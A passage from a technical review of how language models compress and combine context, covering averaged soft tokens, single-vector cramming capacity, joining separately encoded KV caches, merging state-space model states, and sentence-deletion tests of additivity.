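Li and colleagues compared averaging the hidden states of each block with concatenating them. The network before the decoder then shrinks the result to the width of a single soft token. Averaging scored about as well as concatenation on the shorter RULER tasks (91.8 against 92.3 at 4×, and 75.1 against 74.5 at 16×) and better on GSM8K at both ratios, even though concatenation gives the network every hidden state in its original order. On LongHealth, concatenation was 6 to 9 points ahead at all three ratios. Li and colleagues chose averaging for their main models.

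An average of token vectors can preserve each token's content if the encoder puts that content in different directions. Suppose one token's content is a number a and the next token's is a number b. If the encoder writes them as (a, 0) and (b, 0), their average is ((a + b)/2, 0), and nobody can recover a and b. If it writes (a, 0) and (0, b) instead, the average is (a/2, b/2), which preserves both. An encoder trained with its output averaged can learn this separation, but ordinary hidden states are not trained this way.

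Averaging also works much better when the encoder reads enough text at once for each hidden state to include information from the surrounding text. Li and colleagues trained versions at 16× compression in which the encoder read either 16 or 256 tokens at a time. With 16, it read the block behind each soft token without any surrounding text. Increasing the window to 256 tokens raised the score on the shorter RULER tasks from 24.9 to 58.4 and on GSM8K from 46.6 to 76.8, but on LongHealth only from 56.5 to 62.3.

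The main limitation of the evidence from compression is that the best results depend on a trained encoder that has read the neighbouring text, so they provide little evidence about adding up the vectors of an unmodified model or of sentences read separately. The version with 16-token windows comes closer to testing separate reading, and its low scores are discouraging. Larger units, such as separately encoded documents, might lose less because fewer sentences would be cut off from their context.

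### Should the encoder read in both directions?

The two studies disagree on this point. With other settings equal, Li and colleagues found that a left-to-right encoder scored 75.1 on the shorter RULER tasks and 81.1 on GSM8K, while a bidirectional one scored 71.6 and 74.5. Left-to-right encoders also had lower prediction error when Li and colleagues trained all the parts from scratch, which suggests that the advantage isn't due only to the encoder's earlier left-to-right training.

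Li and colleagues' result is more direct evidence about reading direction, because they changed nothing else. Feldman and Artzi compared bidirectional averages with left-to-right compression tokens, and their list of variations doesn't include left-to-right averages. The better direction could still depend on the texts, since Feldman and Artzi's encoder read each short text in full, while Li and colleagues' encoder read long texts in windows of 1,024 tokens.

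The direction of attention also matters for composition, because rewriting a document's ending would change the average of the first paragraph's token vectors in a bidirectional model, but not in a left-to-right one.

### Going back to the original text

Li and colleagues gave the model the text compressed 16×, in numbered chunks of 1,024 tokens. Because soft tokens are worst at preserving exact details, the model also had a tool that returns the original words of any chunk. The table shows the percentage of hidden facts the model found, averaged over eight RULER tasks with 50 questions each.

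| Length of text | Soft tokens only | With expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 80.9 | 99.4 |
| 8,000 tokens | 75.9 | 99.1 |
| 16,000 tokens | 69.6 | 95.1 |

On the task with the lowest score at 16,000 tokens, expansion raised accuracy from 26 to 86 percent. However, the model was allowed enough expansions to reopen the entire text. A text of 4,000 tokens has only about four chunks, and the model could make up to 16 expansions. At 16,000 tokens, there were about 16 chunks and the limit was 32 expansions. The scores alone therefore don't show how well the model could use the soft tokens to choose which chunks to open. Counting the chunks it opened before finding the answer would help measure this.

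The same 16× model can compress its own reasoning. Once the model has written 768 tokens, the encoder turns the oldest 512 into 32 soft tokens, and it repeats this after every further 512. The question and at least the most recent 256 tokens stay as ordinary text. On the 5,000 problems of the MATH test set, compression lowered accuracy from 92.5 to 90.5 percent and reduced the average length of the KV cache by a factor of 3.1.

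This is the best case so far for replacing text with averages, but it may be an easy one because solutions often restate intermediate results and the model can still see the question and its latest steps. A run that deleted the old reasoning without adding soft tokens would show how much of the 90.5 percent depends on them.

### Some texts need one vector and others need many

If every segment gets exactly one vector, it matters how much segments vary in the space they need. *FlexComp* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compressed 510-token chunks into 1, 10 or 34 vectors (soft tokens), using Llama-3.2-1B and three methods based on compression tokens. With the best method, F1 on familiar kinds of questions was 54.9 with 34 vectors, 46.3 with 10 and 39.1 with 1.

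These averages combine questions that needed very different numbers of vectors. Among 183,000 training questions that the model could answer reasonably well with 34 vectors, one vector was nearly as good for 61 percent, while 18 percent needed ten and 21 percent needed all 34. For a few questions, one vector gave the right answer where 34 gave a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra surface detail can mislead the decoder.

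The 61 percent probably overestimates how often one vector can replace a text, because some of those questions may need no text at all. Zhao and colleagues' questions include TriviaQA, on which Feldman and Artzi found that Qwen3-1.7B scored 25 without seeing the passage. The teacher-normalised score corrects for questions a model can answer without the text.

### How much can one vector hold?

The losses at high ratios could mean that a single vector has too little room. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested this by doing without an encoder. They put one adjustable vector m in front of a text, froze the language model, and changed the numbers in m step by step to minimise

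−Σ log p(xᵢ | m, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is token i of the text. The search starts afresh for every text. It is far too slow for practical compression, but it shows whether a suitable vector exists.

A vector's size limits how much text it can specify. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so one vector can't specify more than about 3,860 arbitrary tokens. Kuratov and colleagues found vectors from which Llama-3.1-8B could predict up to 1,568 tokens of a book with at least 99 percent accuracy. The figure was the same for fan fiction published after the model's release, so it doesn't depend on the model having memorised the text. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

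The vector has to supply only what the model would otherwise get wrong, so random words take up more space than predictable text. Kuratov and colleagues measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed, and the amounts were similar, at about 4,870 for books, 4,770 for fan fiction and 4,540 for random words. The number of tokens the vector can hold therefore depends on how predictable the text is. If a model needs an average of 3 bits to predict each token of a novel, 4,800 bits will cover 1,600 tokens, but only 800 if it needs 6 bits.

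The number of tokens that can be stored grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. In Llama-3.2-1B, 16 vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens, or 448 tokens per vector. So capacity doesn't limit the trained compressors at 16 or even 128 tokens per vector. The difficulty is finding good vectors in one encoder pass and making them useful for more than reproducing the text.

### A score of 99.96 percent that hides failure

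These experiments measure accuracy under teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct earlier tokens each time it predicts the next one. When a model writes freely, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions on texts of 1,568 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was 99.96 percent under teacher forcing, or less than one wrong token per text, but the model reproduced only 40 percent of the tokens on average when it wrote freely.

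The standard deviation around that average is 49 points, about what one would expect if the model reproduced four texts in ten perfectly and got almost nothing right in the others. In another set of runs, teacher-forced accuracy was about 99 percent, but the model reproduced less than 1 percent of the tokens when writing freely. Almost all the teacher-forced mistakes were in the first two tokens, probably because the model has few or no earlier words to help it there. When the model writes freely and gets the opening wrong, it never recovers the rest of the text.

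Tarasov and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the text one token at a time. They optimise the vector until the model reproduces the first token, then add the second and continue from the same vector. They stop when the model can no longer reproduce the text perfectly within a fixed number of optimisation steps. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B could write out an average of 1,438 tokens freely and without error. Restricting the search to 256 adjustable directions raised the average to 1,697. The original claim about capacity therefore still holds, although the measure of success used to support it was too lenient.

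### Reciting a text without being able to use it

These vectors interfere with other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible of four continuations of a passage. They made a vector for each passage and placed it in front of the full passage. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9 to 40.8 percent; guessing would give 25 percent. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test for which the model had to write its answer, accuracy dropped to almost zero. A random vector in the same place did little harm, so the damage must come from something specific to the optimised vector.

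To find out where the damage occurs, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in some of the model's 32 layers and left everything else unchanged. Blocking it in any one of the layers that attend to the vector most had almost no effect on HellaSwag or reproduction, even though the vector receives 20 to 60 percent of all attention in those layers, which are mostly late ones.

When the researchers blocked attention to the vector from the first layer upward, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal after only the first several layers, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. When they blocked it from the last layer downward, accuracy stayed low until the blocking reached the early layers. The vector's influence had already spread to other positions in those layers, so blocking attention only in later layers made no difference. The interactions that let the model recite the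 text therefore occur in the same early layers as those that disrupt its other work.

The cramming objective helps explain this, because it scores only the model's prediction of each word after the text's own preceding words. For the text "The board approved the merger in May", it rewards predicting "May" after "The board approved the merger in" but not after "When did the board approve the merger?" A vector could therefore satisfy the objective by acting as a list of corrections to what the model would have written anyway. The model can recover the whole text from such a list, but to answer a question it might have to recite the text first, which would fill the positions that the vector was supposed to save.

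The HellaSwag experiment shows interference, but it doesn't test this account directly because the original passage was still there. A more direct test would give the model only the crammed vector and ask about the text. Li and colleagues did something close to this while developing their compressor. When they trained it only to repeat texts, it did so almost perfectly but couldn't perform any other task, even with the decoder frozen. When they trained it only to predict what came next, the decoder could use the soft tokens for other tasks but often lost exact strings of characters. They trained their final models on both objectives.

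Crammed vectors are also poorly suited to composition. Tarasov and colleagues found that different optimisation runs for the same text, starting from the same point, ended at vectors that were far apart and nearly at right angles, though all worked equally well. They also looked for 256 directions that many texts could share. In SmolLM2-1.7B, directions fitted jointly to 50 texts could encode an average of 742 tokens of each text, but only 9 tokens of each when applied to 50 new texts. If one sentence can have two unrelated vectors, there is little reason to expect the sum of two sentences' crammed vectors to work for both sentences.

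## Can segments be encoded separately and combined afterwards?

Encoding is distributive if encoding segments separately and then combining them gives the same result as encoding the joined text. Trained compressors are a poor test because their encoders usually read the neighbouring text too, and they did much worse when the encoder saw only 16 tokens at a time. Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents are a more direct test, because the same document is retrieved repeatedly with different documents before it. In *KVShareArena*, Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) cite a production service that had to reprocess three quarters of the passages it retrieved for each question. A model that could encode each document once and combine the results later would avoid most of that work.

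### Joining separately computed caches

Software can run a transformer on each document alone and store the resulting KV cache. When a question arrives, the software places the caches of the retrieved documents end to end. The model then processes only the question, whose tokens can attend to every stored key and value.

This procedure is an easier test than replacing each document with one vector, because it doesn't pool anything and a 500-token document still takes up 500 positions. If an unmodified model can't use the separate caches, it probably can't use averages of them either.

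Each document was encoded as if it started at position 1, so the positions in the joined cache overlap. Most current models mark position by rotating queries and keys. A key at position p turns through an angle pθ, and its attention score depends only on how far the query's angle is from the key's. To move a key from position 2 to position 102, the software rotates it by another 100θ. In general,

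k at position p + Δ = R_Δ × (k at position p),

where R_Δ is the rotation for a shift of Δ positions. Values don't encode position and stay as they are. This step, position alignment, costs almost nothing and introduces no error of its own.

After alignment, the first layer's keys and values match those from joint reading, but the later layers still have two problems.

One problem is that tokens in separately encoded documents can't attend to each other. Suppose one document names the director of a film and a later one says where that director was born. If the model encodes them together, the hidden states at the director's name in the later document can include information about the film. If it encodes them separately, it can connect the two facts only at the question's tokens.

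The other problem is that a text's first token tends to attract a lot of attention, and a cache joined from twenty documents contains twenty such tokens. In *KV Packet*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged the attention from questions to documents in Llama-3.1-8B and found a sharp spike at the start of every document.

Errors also occur beyond the first few tokens of a document. *CacheRepair* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and joint caches in Qwen2.5-3B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. In documents after the first, the relative error of the keys was 0.31 in the first eight tokens and 0.18 in the remaining tokens, which are far more numerous.

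### Repairing the joined cache

Selective recomputation runs the model again on some of the document tokens, with the earlier documents in its context. CacheBlend chooses the tokens whose cached vectors in an early layer differ most from those computed when the documents are encoded together. LegoLink recomputes the vectors of only the first few tokens in each document.

Fine-tuning instead teaches the model to answer from documents it has encoded separately. Block-Attention relies on fine-tuning alone. *KVLink* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) also adds up to five trained "link tokens" after each document. The link tokens can attend to all the earlier documents, and the question can attend to the link tokens. The software must recompute the link tokens for each combination of documents, but it can reuse everything else.

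KV Packet leaves the model unchanged and wraps every document in the same 16 trained vectors, eight before it and eight after. Chen and colleagues train these vectors to minimise the KL divergence between the model's predictions from the separately encoded documents and its predictions when it reads all the documents together. Because the model still encodes each document alone, the vectors can't carry information between documents, but they can absorb the attention that would otherwise go to each document's first token.

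CacheRepair trains a separate network, with 9 to 159 million parameters, to predict a correction for every key and value in the joined cache. The corrections can include information from earlier documents. On 256 MuSiQue questions, the KL divergence from joint reading fell from 1.73 to 0.56 with this network. The repaired predictions are much closer to those from joint reading, but still clearly different.

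### How much of the documents' benefit survives

Shi and colleagues tested many of these repairs under the same conditions, with five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters and 2,150 questions. For each model and type of question, they measured two reference scores. The floor is the model's F1 score without any documents, and the ceiling is its score when it processes the same documents together. They then calculated

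(score with separate caches − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

which has the same form as the teacher-normalised score for compressors, so 1 means as good as joint reading. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Method | Scientific papers | Single documents | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position alignment only | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| CacheBlend, about 17% of computation repeated | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
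| LegoLink, two tokens per segment | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| APE, adjusts attention weights | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Block-Attention | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| KV Packet | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Position alignment alone keeps more than half the benefit of the documents on the first two types of question. So transformers are partly distributive without any training for it, at least when every token keeps its own vectors. On multi-hop questions, which combine facts from several documents, alignment keeps only a fifth, and the best repair about half. (A method called KVCOMM scored 1.00 on multi-hop questions, but only because it found no cached documents to reuse and recomputed everything.)

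The averages hide large differences between models. On multi-hop questions, position alignment scored 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B but 0.03 in Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. Block-Attention's fine-tuning made four of the five models worse at answering from jointly read documents, so its low scores are partly due to damage to the models themselves.

Multi-hop questions lose more than the first two types, but references to text outside the segment can't be the main reason. If they were, the first two types should lose more, because their segments are 512-token windows cut from one long document and should be full of references to earlier windows. The multi-hop segments are whole Wikipedia articles that make sense alone.

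Combining several segments seems to cause the trouble. In a smaller test, Shi and colleagues had one copy of Qwen3-8B read some documents and write a note, then gave only the note's cache to a second copy. With position alignment, the second copy's answers came close to the ceiling. However, the first copy could see the documents when it computed the cache, so the note's vectors may contain information from them that the note's words don't.

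### Is missing attention or the boundary to blame?

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two problems on 2,000 HotpotQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the trained boundary vectors and restored attention between documents.

| Condition | F1 |
|---|---|
| Separate documents, position alignment only | 0.215 |
| Separate documents with boundary vectors | 0.423 |
| Boundary vectors and attention between documents | 0.443 |
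| Ordinary joint reading | 0.460 |

The boundary vectors recovered 85 percent of the loss, and restoring attention added only 0.02. This is plausible because the question's tokens can still attend to every document and combine the facts.

Researchers can repair 85 percent of the loss without attention between documents, but the boundaries did not necessarily cause that much of it. Restoring attention without the boundary vectors is ordinary joint reading, which recovers the whole loss.

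This result seems to conflict with the low multi-hop scores in the comparison by Shi and colleagues, who also used HotpotQA. KV Packet scored 0.61 there with the same Llama model. The 85 percent is measured from separate caches with position alignment, while the 0.61 is measured from no documents. Measuring both from position alignment makes the disagreement larger. Position alignment alone scored 0.41 in the comparison, so KV Packet recovered 0.20 of the remaining 0.59, or 34 percent.

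Text length probably explains much of this gap. Shi and colleagues used whole Wikipedia articles, up to 29,000 tokens per question, whereas the original HotpotQA supplies short paragraphs. When Chen and colleagues tested KV Packet on finding facts hidden in long texts, it recovered 71 percent of the loss with four segments and 8,000 tokens, but 60 percent with sixteen segments and 32,000 tokens. Training data also affects the results, since boundary vectors trained only on short biographies gave lower HotpotQA scores than no repair at all. But Shi and colleagues included HotpotQA in the training data, so training data is a less likely explanation for this gap.

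The two results are compatible, because Shi and colleagues measured how much was lost, not the cause. Their scores give some support to the idea that attention between articles is less important. CacheBlend restores some of that attention and KV Packet restores none, yet KV Packet did better on multi-hop questions. CacheBlend did better on windows from a single document, where attention between segments should matter more.

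Yang and colleagues provide a similar comparison, since they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B both with and without link tokens. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Version | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Separate documents, position alignment only | 24.6 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuned, no link tokens | 65.9 | 28.8 |
| Fine-tuned, five link tokens | 69.5 | 35.8 |
| Fine-tuned, documents read together | 74.3 | 41.5 |

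On HotpotQA, fine-tuning without any attention between documents closed 83 percent of the gap between the first and last rows, and the link tokens closed another 7 percent. On MuSiQue, the figures were 68 and 18 percent. So attention between documents appears to matter more when a question requires a longer chain of facts. But fine-tuning also gave the model practice at answering questions, which helped even when the model read documents together, and the link tokens may help partly by softening the boundaries.

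Chen and colleagues also varied the number of boundaries while keeping the text the same. Llama-3.2-3B encoded each question's twenty MuSiQue documents either one by one or in groups of up to four. Grouping raised F1 from 0.133 to 0.208, compared with 0.235 for joint reading. On simplified questions that asked only for the last fact in the chain, grouping raised F1 from 0.316 to 0.414, compared with 0.449 for joint reading. Answering those questions shouldn't require connecting documents, so having fewer boundaries probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

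When Wang and colleagues prevented the repair network in CacheRepair from passing information between documents, F1 on MuSiQue fell from 0.246 to 0.013. The cache scored 0.146 without any repair, so the restricted network must have damaged it. The drop therefore shows that their training method needs information to pass between documents, but it doesn't show that good answers depend on this.

### Many segments

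Small losses at each boundary could add up in long texts. Tachibana, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on the RULER tasks. A 124,000-token text in this test consists of more than 200 separately encoded segments.

| Version | 4,000 tokens | 124,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position alignment only | 71.6 | 1.9 |
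| Fine-tuned for separate reading | 82.7 | 6.2 |
| 15% of tokens recomputed | 84.0 | 47.0 |
| Both repairs | 86.5 | 56.7 |
| Read together | 94.8 | 80.2 |

Encoding segments separately works fairly well on short texts and fails almost completely on long ones. Tachibana and colleagues found that, of the two repairs, fine-tuning reduces the typical error in the keys, while recomputation removes the few very large errors. At the same text length, putting sixteen documents in each segment narrowed the remaining gap to joint encoding from 24.5 to 15.8 points, so the number of segments causes part of the loss.

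Scores again vary widely by task, which the averages don't show. At 4,000 tokens, position alignment alone scored 98.7 on finding a single fact, which hardly requires joint reading. It scored only 31.8 on following a chain of variable assignments across segments, which does require it. Joint reading scored 100 on both tasks, and using both repairs raised the chain-following score to 70.8.

### What joint reading writes into the vectors

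Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, show that encoding two records separately leaves out information about whether the later one replaces a value in the earlier one. They used pairs in which the later record might replace a value, confirm it, or concern something else, and trained classifiers to recognise replacements from the model's keys and values for both records. With Qwen3.8-27B, a classifier scored 0.862 when the model had read the records together and 0.514 when it had read them separately. Guessing would score 0.5.

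The separate caches almost certainly contained everything needed to compare the records, but the classifier, a much simpler combining function than the model, couldn't make the comparison from them. When the model reads the records together, it compares them and stores the result in the cache. The best way to read out that result varied between models, so a different classifier might still do better with the separate caches.

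A second experiment shows that models use such traces. In one example, a history states that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics. A later update names Andrew Stanton as the creator. Zhou and colleagues blocked attention to the original creator record and asked who employed the character's creator before the update. Qwen3-32B answered 82 percent of such questions correctly. They then recomputed the later hidden states with the old record still blocked, and accuracy fell to 45 percent. In two smaller models, accuracy fell by 20 and 41 percentage points.

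So the later states had contained a link to a record that the model could no longer read. Recomputing them isn't quite the same as encoding the records separately, because with separate caches the model could still read the original record. The link can also lower accuracy. On questions about the current situation, recomputing raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 84 to 96 percent, presumably because it removed traces of the outdated fact.

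### Combining predictions instead of caches

If separate caches are hard to join, a system can let the model predict from each document separately and combine the predictions. Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, do this one token at a time. For document k, they adjust the model's scores for all possible next tokens to

(1 + β) sₖ − β s₀ + γ log rₖ.

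Here sₖ is the list of token scores given document k, s₀ is the list given no document, and rₖ is a search engine's estimate of the document's relevance. β and γ control how much the no-document scores and the relevance estimate count. The system writes the token with the highest adjusted score across all documents, then adds it to the text after every document.

This last step lets the system connect facts from different documents. For example, once the model has written a director's name from one document, it can look for that name in the others. With Mistral-Nemo and 90 retrieved documents, the method correctly answered 66 percent of HotpotQA questions and 34 to 36 percent of MuSiQue questions. With all the documents in one prompt, the model scored 64 percent on HotpotQA and 28 percent on MuSiQue.

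The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ordinary prompt doesn't include the relevance estimates. Without those estimates, the method scored 57 percent on HotpotQA, below joint reading. That is still a good result for documents the model never read together. But the method combines predictions for one particular question, so it never produces a vector for the set of documents.

### Recurrent models have an exact rule for joined text

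State-space models such as Mamba-2 don't keep a vector for every token. They read a text from left to right and update a state of fixed size, which serves as a running summary. In one layer, each number in the state changes according to

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where bₜ is what token t adds and aₜ, the decay, is the fraction of the old state that survives. Both depend on the layer's input at that token.

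Suppose segment B has two tokens and reading starts from some state h₀. The state after the first token is a₁h₀ + b₁. After the second it is

a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

The part in brackets is the state that B would produce alone, starting from zero. Call it S(B), and call the product of B's decays D(B). If B follows A, then h₀ is S(A), so

S(AB) = D(B) S(A) + S(B).

The combined state is the earlier segment's state multiplied by the later segment's decay, plus the later segment's state. The same argument works for segments of any length.

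Suppose that, for one number in the state, S(A) = 10, S(B) = 3 and B's two decays are 0.5 and 0.8. Then D(B) is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the state for the joined text is 0.4 × 10 + 3 = 7. The joined text's decay is D(A) × D(B). Because each join uses only the segments' S and D and produces S and D for the joined text, the software can combine sentences into sections and sections into documents without rereading the text.

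Distributivity therefore holds exactly in a single layer, with a very simple combining function. The rule for merging attention is also exact, but each result applies to only one query, whereas a recurrent state is the same for every query.

With more than one layer, the rule is only approximate because the later layers' inputs at B depend on A, as they do in transformers. Mamba-2 layers also mix each token with the few tokens before it, so the rule has small errors at the start of B even in the first layer.

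### PICASO averages over the possible orders

The joined state depends on which segment comes last. If D(A) is 0.9, putting B before A gives 0.9 × 3 + 10, or 12.7, instead of 7. Retrieved documents usually have no natural order, so *PICASO* (Liu, Achille and colleagues, 2025) averages the joined states over different orders, which gives 9.85 in this example.

For two segments, the average works out to

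½ (1 + D(B)) S(A) + ½ (1 + D(A)) S(B).

This is the sum of the two states when the decays are close to 1, so that the model retains almost everything, and their plain average when the decays are close to 0. The decays therefore determine whether to sum or average, and the choice can differ for each number in the state.

Ten segments have over three million possible orders, but the software doesn't have to compute them one by one. The number of operations needed to average over all of them grows with the cube of the number of segments. Averaging over only the rotations of one order (ABC, BCA and CAB for three segments) takes less computation and gave almost identical results.

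Liu and colleagues tested the method on Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. The table shows the model's prediction error (lower is better) on answers from MSMARCO, a set of search questions with retrieved passages. The fine-tuned model was trained on states that PICASO had combined.

| Context | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 2.42 | 1.79 |
| Plain average of states | 2.04 | 1.20 |
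| Decay rule, one order | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| Decay rule, averaged over orders | 1.52 | 0.65 |
| Passages read together | 1.42 | 0.65 |

Without fine-tuning, the decay rule gave 86 percent of the benefit of reading the passages together, and averaging over passage orders raised this to 90 percent. A plain average of the states gave 38 percent. After fine-tuning, PICASO matched joint reading. These results are better evidence for distributivity than most of the transformer results, because each passage contributes one fixed-size state and the unmodified model can use the combined state.

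On Wikipedia text, the original model used up to ten retrieved segments to predict how a passage continues. PICASO lowered the model's prediction error by 10.1 percent on average, while reading the segments jointly lowered it by 11.1 percent and plain averaging by 8.5 percent. Neither test requires the model to connect facts from different segments, so both may be closer to looking up a single fact than to following a chain of facts.

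### Plain averages work after fine-tuning

In *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models*, Jafari, Bergen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still answer multi-hop questions from the plain average of several states, without any decay rule. They call states "soupable" if it can. Their main model was Mamba-2 with 8 billion parameters.

Averaging worked well only after fine-tuning. On HotpotQA with five documents, the original model gave exactly the right answer 2.6 percent of the time from averaged states and 8.5 percent from jointly read documents. When Jafari and colleagues trained only the model that reads the average, the score from averaged states rose to 38.8 percent. Training the document encoder as well raised it to 47.8, compared with 49.0 for a model trained on jointly read documents. A model trained and tested without documents scored 18.8, so averaging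 kept about 96 percent of the gain from reading the documents jointly.

Summing the states instead of averaging them did nearly as well on five documents but much worse on ten, scoring 25.0 against 38.7 for averaging. The models were trained on five documents at a time, and a sum of ten states has a larger norm than any sum in their training.

Jafari and colleagues tested how many segments the model could merge by cutting an 8,000-token text into equal pieces and asking for one value hidden in it. A model trained on 64 pieces scored 39.8 percent with 64 but 0.1 percent with 256. After further training on 128 pieces, it scored 37.3 percent with 256. So a model can use an average of 256 states, but only after training with similar numbers. The model trained on jointly read text scored 35.6 percent on this task, so it is a weak baseline.

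Averaging also beat joint reading on questions about long stories, scoring 50.1 percent against 32.7 percent when each story was split into four pieces. The baseline is again weak, since guessing would score 25 percent. Jafari and colleagues had trained the models on shorter passages, and a recurrent model that reads a whole story at once may have lost much of the beginning by the end, whereas averaging gives every piece the same weight.

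They also tried averaging the KV caches of a transformer, Llama 3 8B. With ten documents, it answered 0.5 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly after fine-tuning, compared with 48.5 percent when it read the documents together. They conclude that averaging works in recurrent models because the state has a fixed size. That may be right, but their procedure put the transformer at a disadvantage. They padded the documents to equal length and averaged position by position, which mixes the fortieth token of one document with unrelated tokens from nine others. They also fine-tuned with a tenth of the learning rate they used for joint reading. A fairer comparison would first pool each document into the same small number of vectors and train the model to use them.

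## What tests would show that composition holds?

Researchers can test composition by deleting sentences from a text, which is simpler than the usual experiments that compare vectors or replace text with them. If each sentence contributes a fixed amount to the model's answer, the effect of deleting any group of sentences should equal the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. This is the closest existing test of additivity over the sentences of a long text.

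### Deleting sentences at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, designed such a test to find out which parts of a context led a model to make a particular statement. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from the full context, and the researchers pick one statement from its response.
2. They delete a random subset of the context's sentences, giving each sentence a 50 percent chance of staying.
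3. They compute the probability p that the model would make the same statement from the shortened context, and convert it to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is another name for the log-odds.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, they fit one weight per sentence so that

logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where d is the number of sentences, b is a constant, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed and 0 if it was deleted. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero.

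In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. A set of 32 random deletions gave a good fit, although 32 measurements can't normally determine 98 weights. It worked because only two sentences mattered much. The logits fell into four clusters, depending on whether the context contained both of these sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither. The effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. In theory, the number of deletions required grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total. If two sentences mattered out of 9,800, the method would need only about twice as many deletions as it does for 98.

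Cohen-Wang and colleagues check the weights on new deletions with the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They delete random subsets of sentences, add up the weights of the sentences that remain, and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the statement. A score of 1 means that the sums put all the shortened contexts in the same order as the actual probabilities. Another common measure is how far the statement's log-probability falls when the sentences with the highest weights are deleted. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains that this measure checks whether the top-ranked sentences matter most, while the LDS checks the predicted effects of many different deletions.

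With 32 deletions per response, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative on both measures, on two sets of questions and one set of news summaries. The alternatives included attention weights and deleting one sentence at a time. The LDS was lower when the deleted units were words instead of sentences, though words were tested on a different set of questions. The researchers suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

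ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs of the model for every response. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to estimate the effect of deleting each part of a context. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) fit one weight for each of the model's attention units, using 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each. They can then score the context segments for a new response without any more deletions. A segment's score is the total attention its tokens receive, with each unit's attention multiplied by its weight. This takes less time than one run of the model, and the scores are about as accurate as those from many deletions.

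This method defines a sentence's score as the sum of its tokens' scores. The researchers fitted the weights to deletions of single tokens, but the scores also predicted well what happened when whole sentences were deleted. This is some evidence that effects add up from tokens to sentences.

### Additive effects and additive vectors are different things

All of these results concern one number, the logit of a statement that the model has already made, so they can't establish that vectors are additive. Suppose the model computes the logit by subtracting 2 from the first number in a vector. The vector is (0, 0) with neither sentence A nor sentence B, (1, 0) with only one of them, and (2, 5) with both. The logits are then −2, −1, −1 and 0, so the effects of A and B on the logit add exactly. Their effects on the vector don't, because the second number is 0 with either sentence alone but 5 with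 both, and the answer to a different question might depend on that number.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose the vector is a single number x, which is 0 with neither sentence, 1 with either and 2 with both. This is exact additivity. If later layers compute

logit = −2 + x + 3 × max(0, x − 1),

the logits are −2, −1, −1 and 3. The two sentences together raise the logit by 5, although each raises it by only 1 alone. Deleting sentences can therefore neither confirm nor rule out additive vectors.

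Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, used sparse autoencoders to write a language model's hidden state at one token as a sum of feature vectors plus a remainder. They then removed random subsets of the 16 strongest features and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Because the vectors add by construction, any failure of the effects to add must come from the rest of the network. They fitted an additive formula to the changes from 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others.

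The additive formula left some variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though often very little, such as about 2 percent for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B. Including pairs of features improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 settings where the researchers tried it, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. When they combined features to steer a model on difficult exam questions, the correlation rose more, from 0.59 to 0.78.

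Ma and colleagues also used a random rotation to divide the same part of the hidden state into 16 different vectors with the same total. In the Mistral example, the unexplained share rose from 2 to 12 percent. How additive a model looks therefore depends partly on how researchers divide its vectors. How they divide text may matter too, since effects that add over sentences might not add over blocks that cut sentences in half.

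### Interactions between sentences

Let f(A) be the logit when the context contains only sentence A, and define f(B), f(AB) and f(none) in the same way. The interaction between A and B is

f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none).

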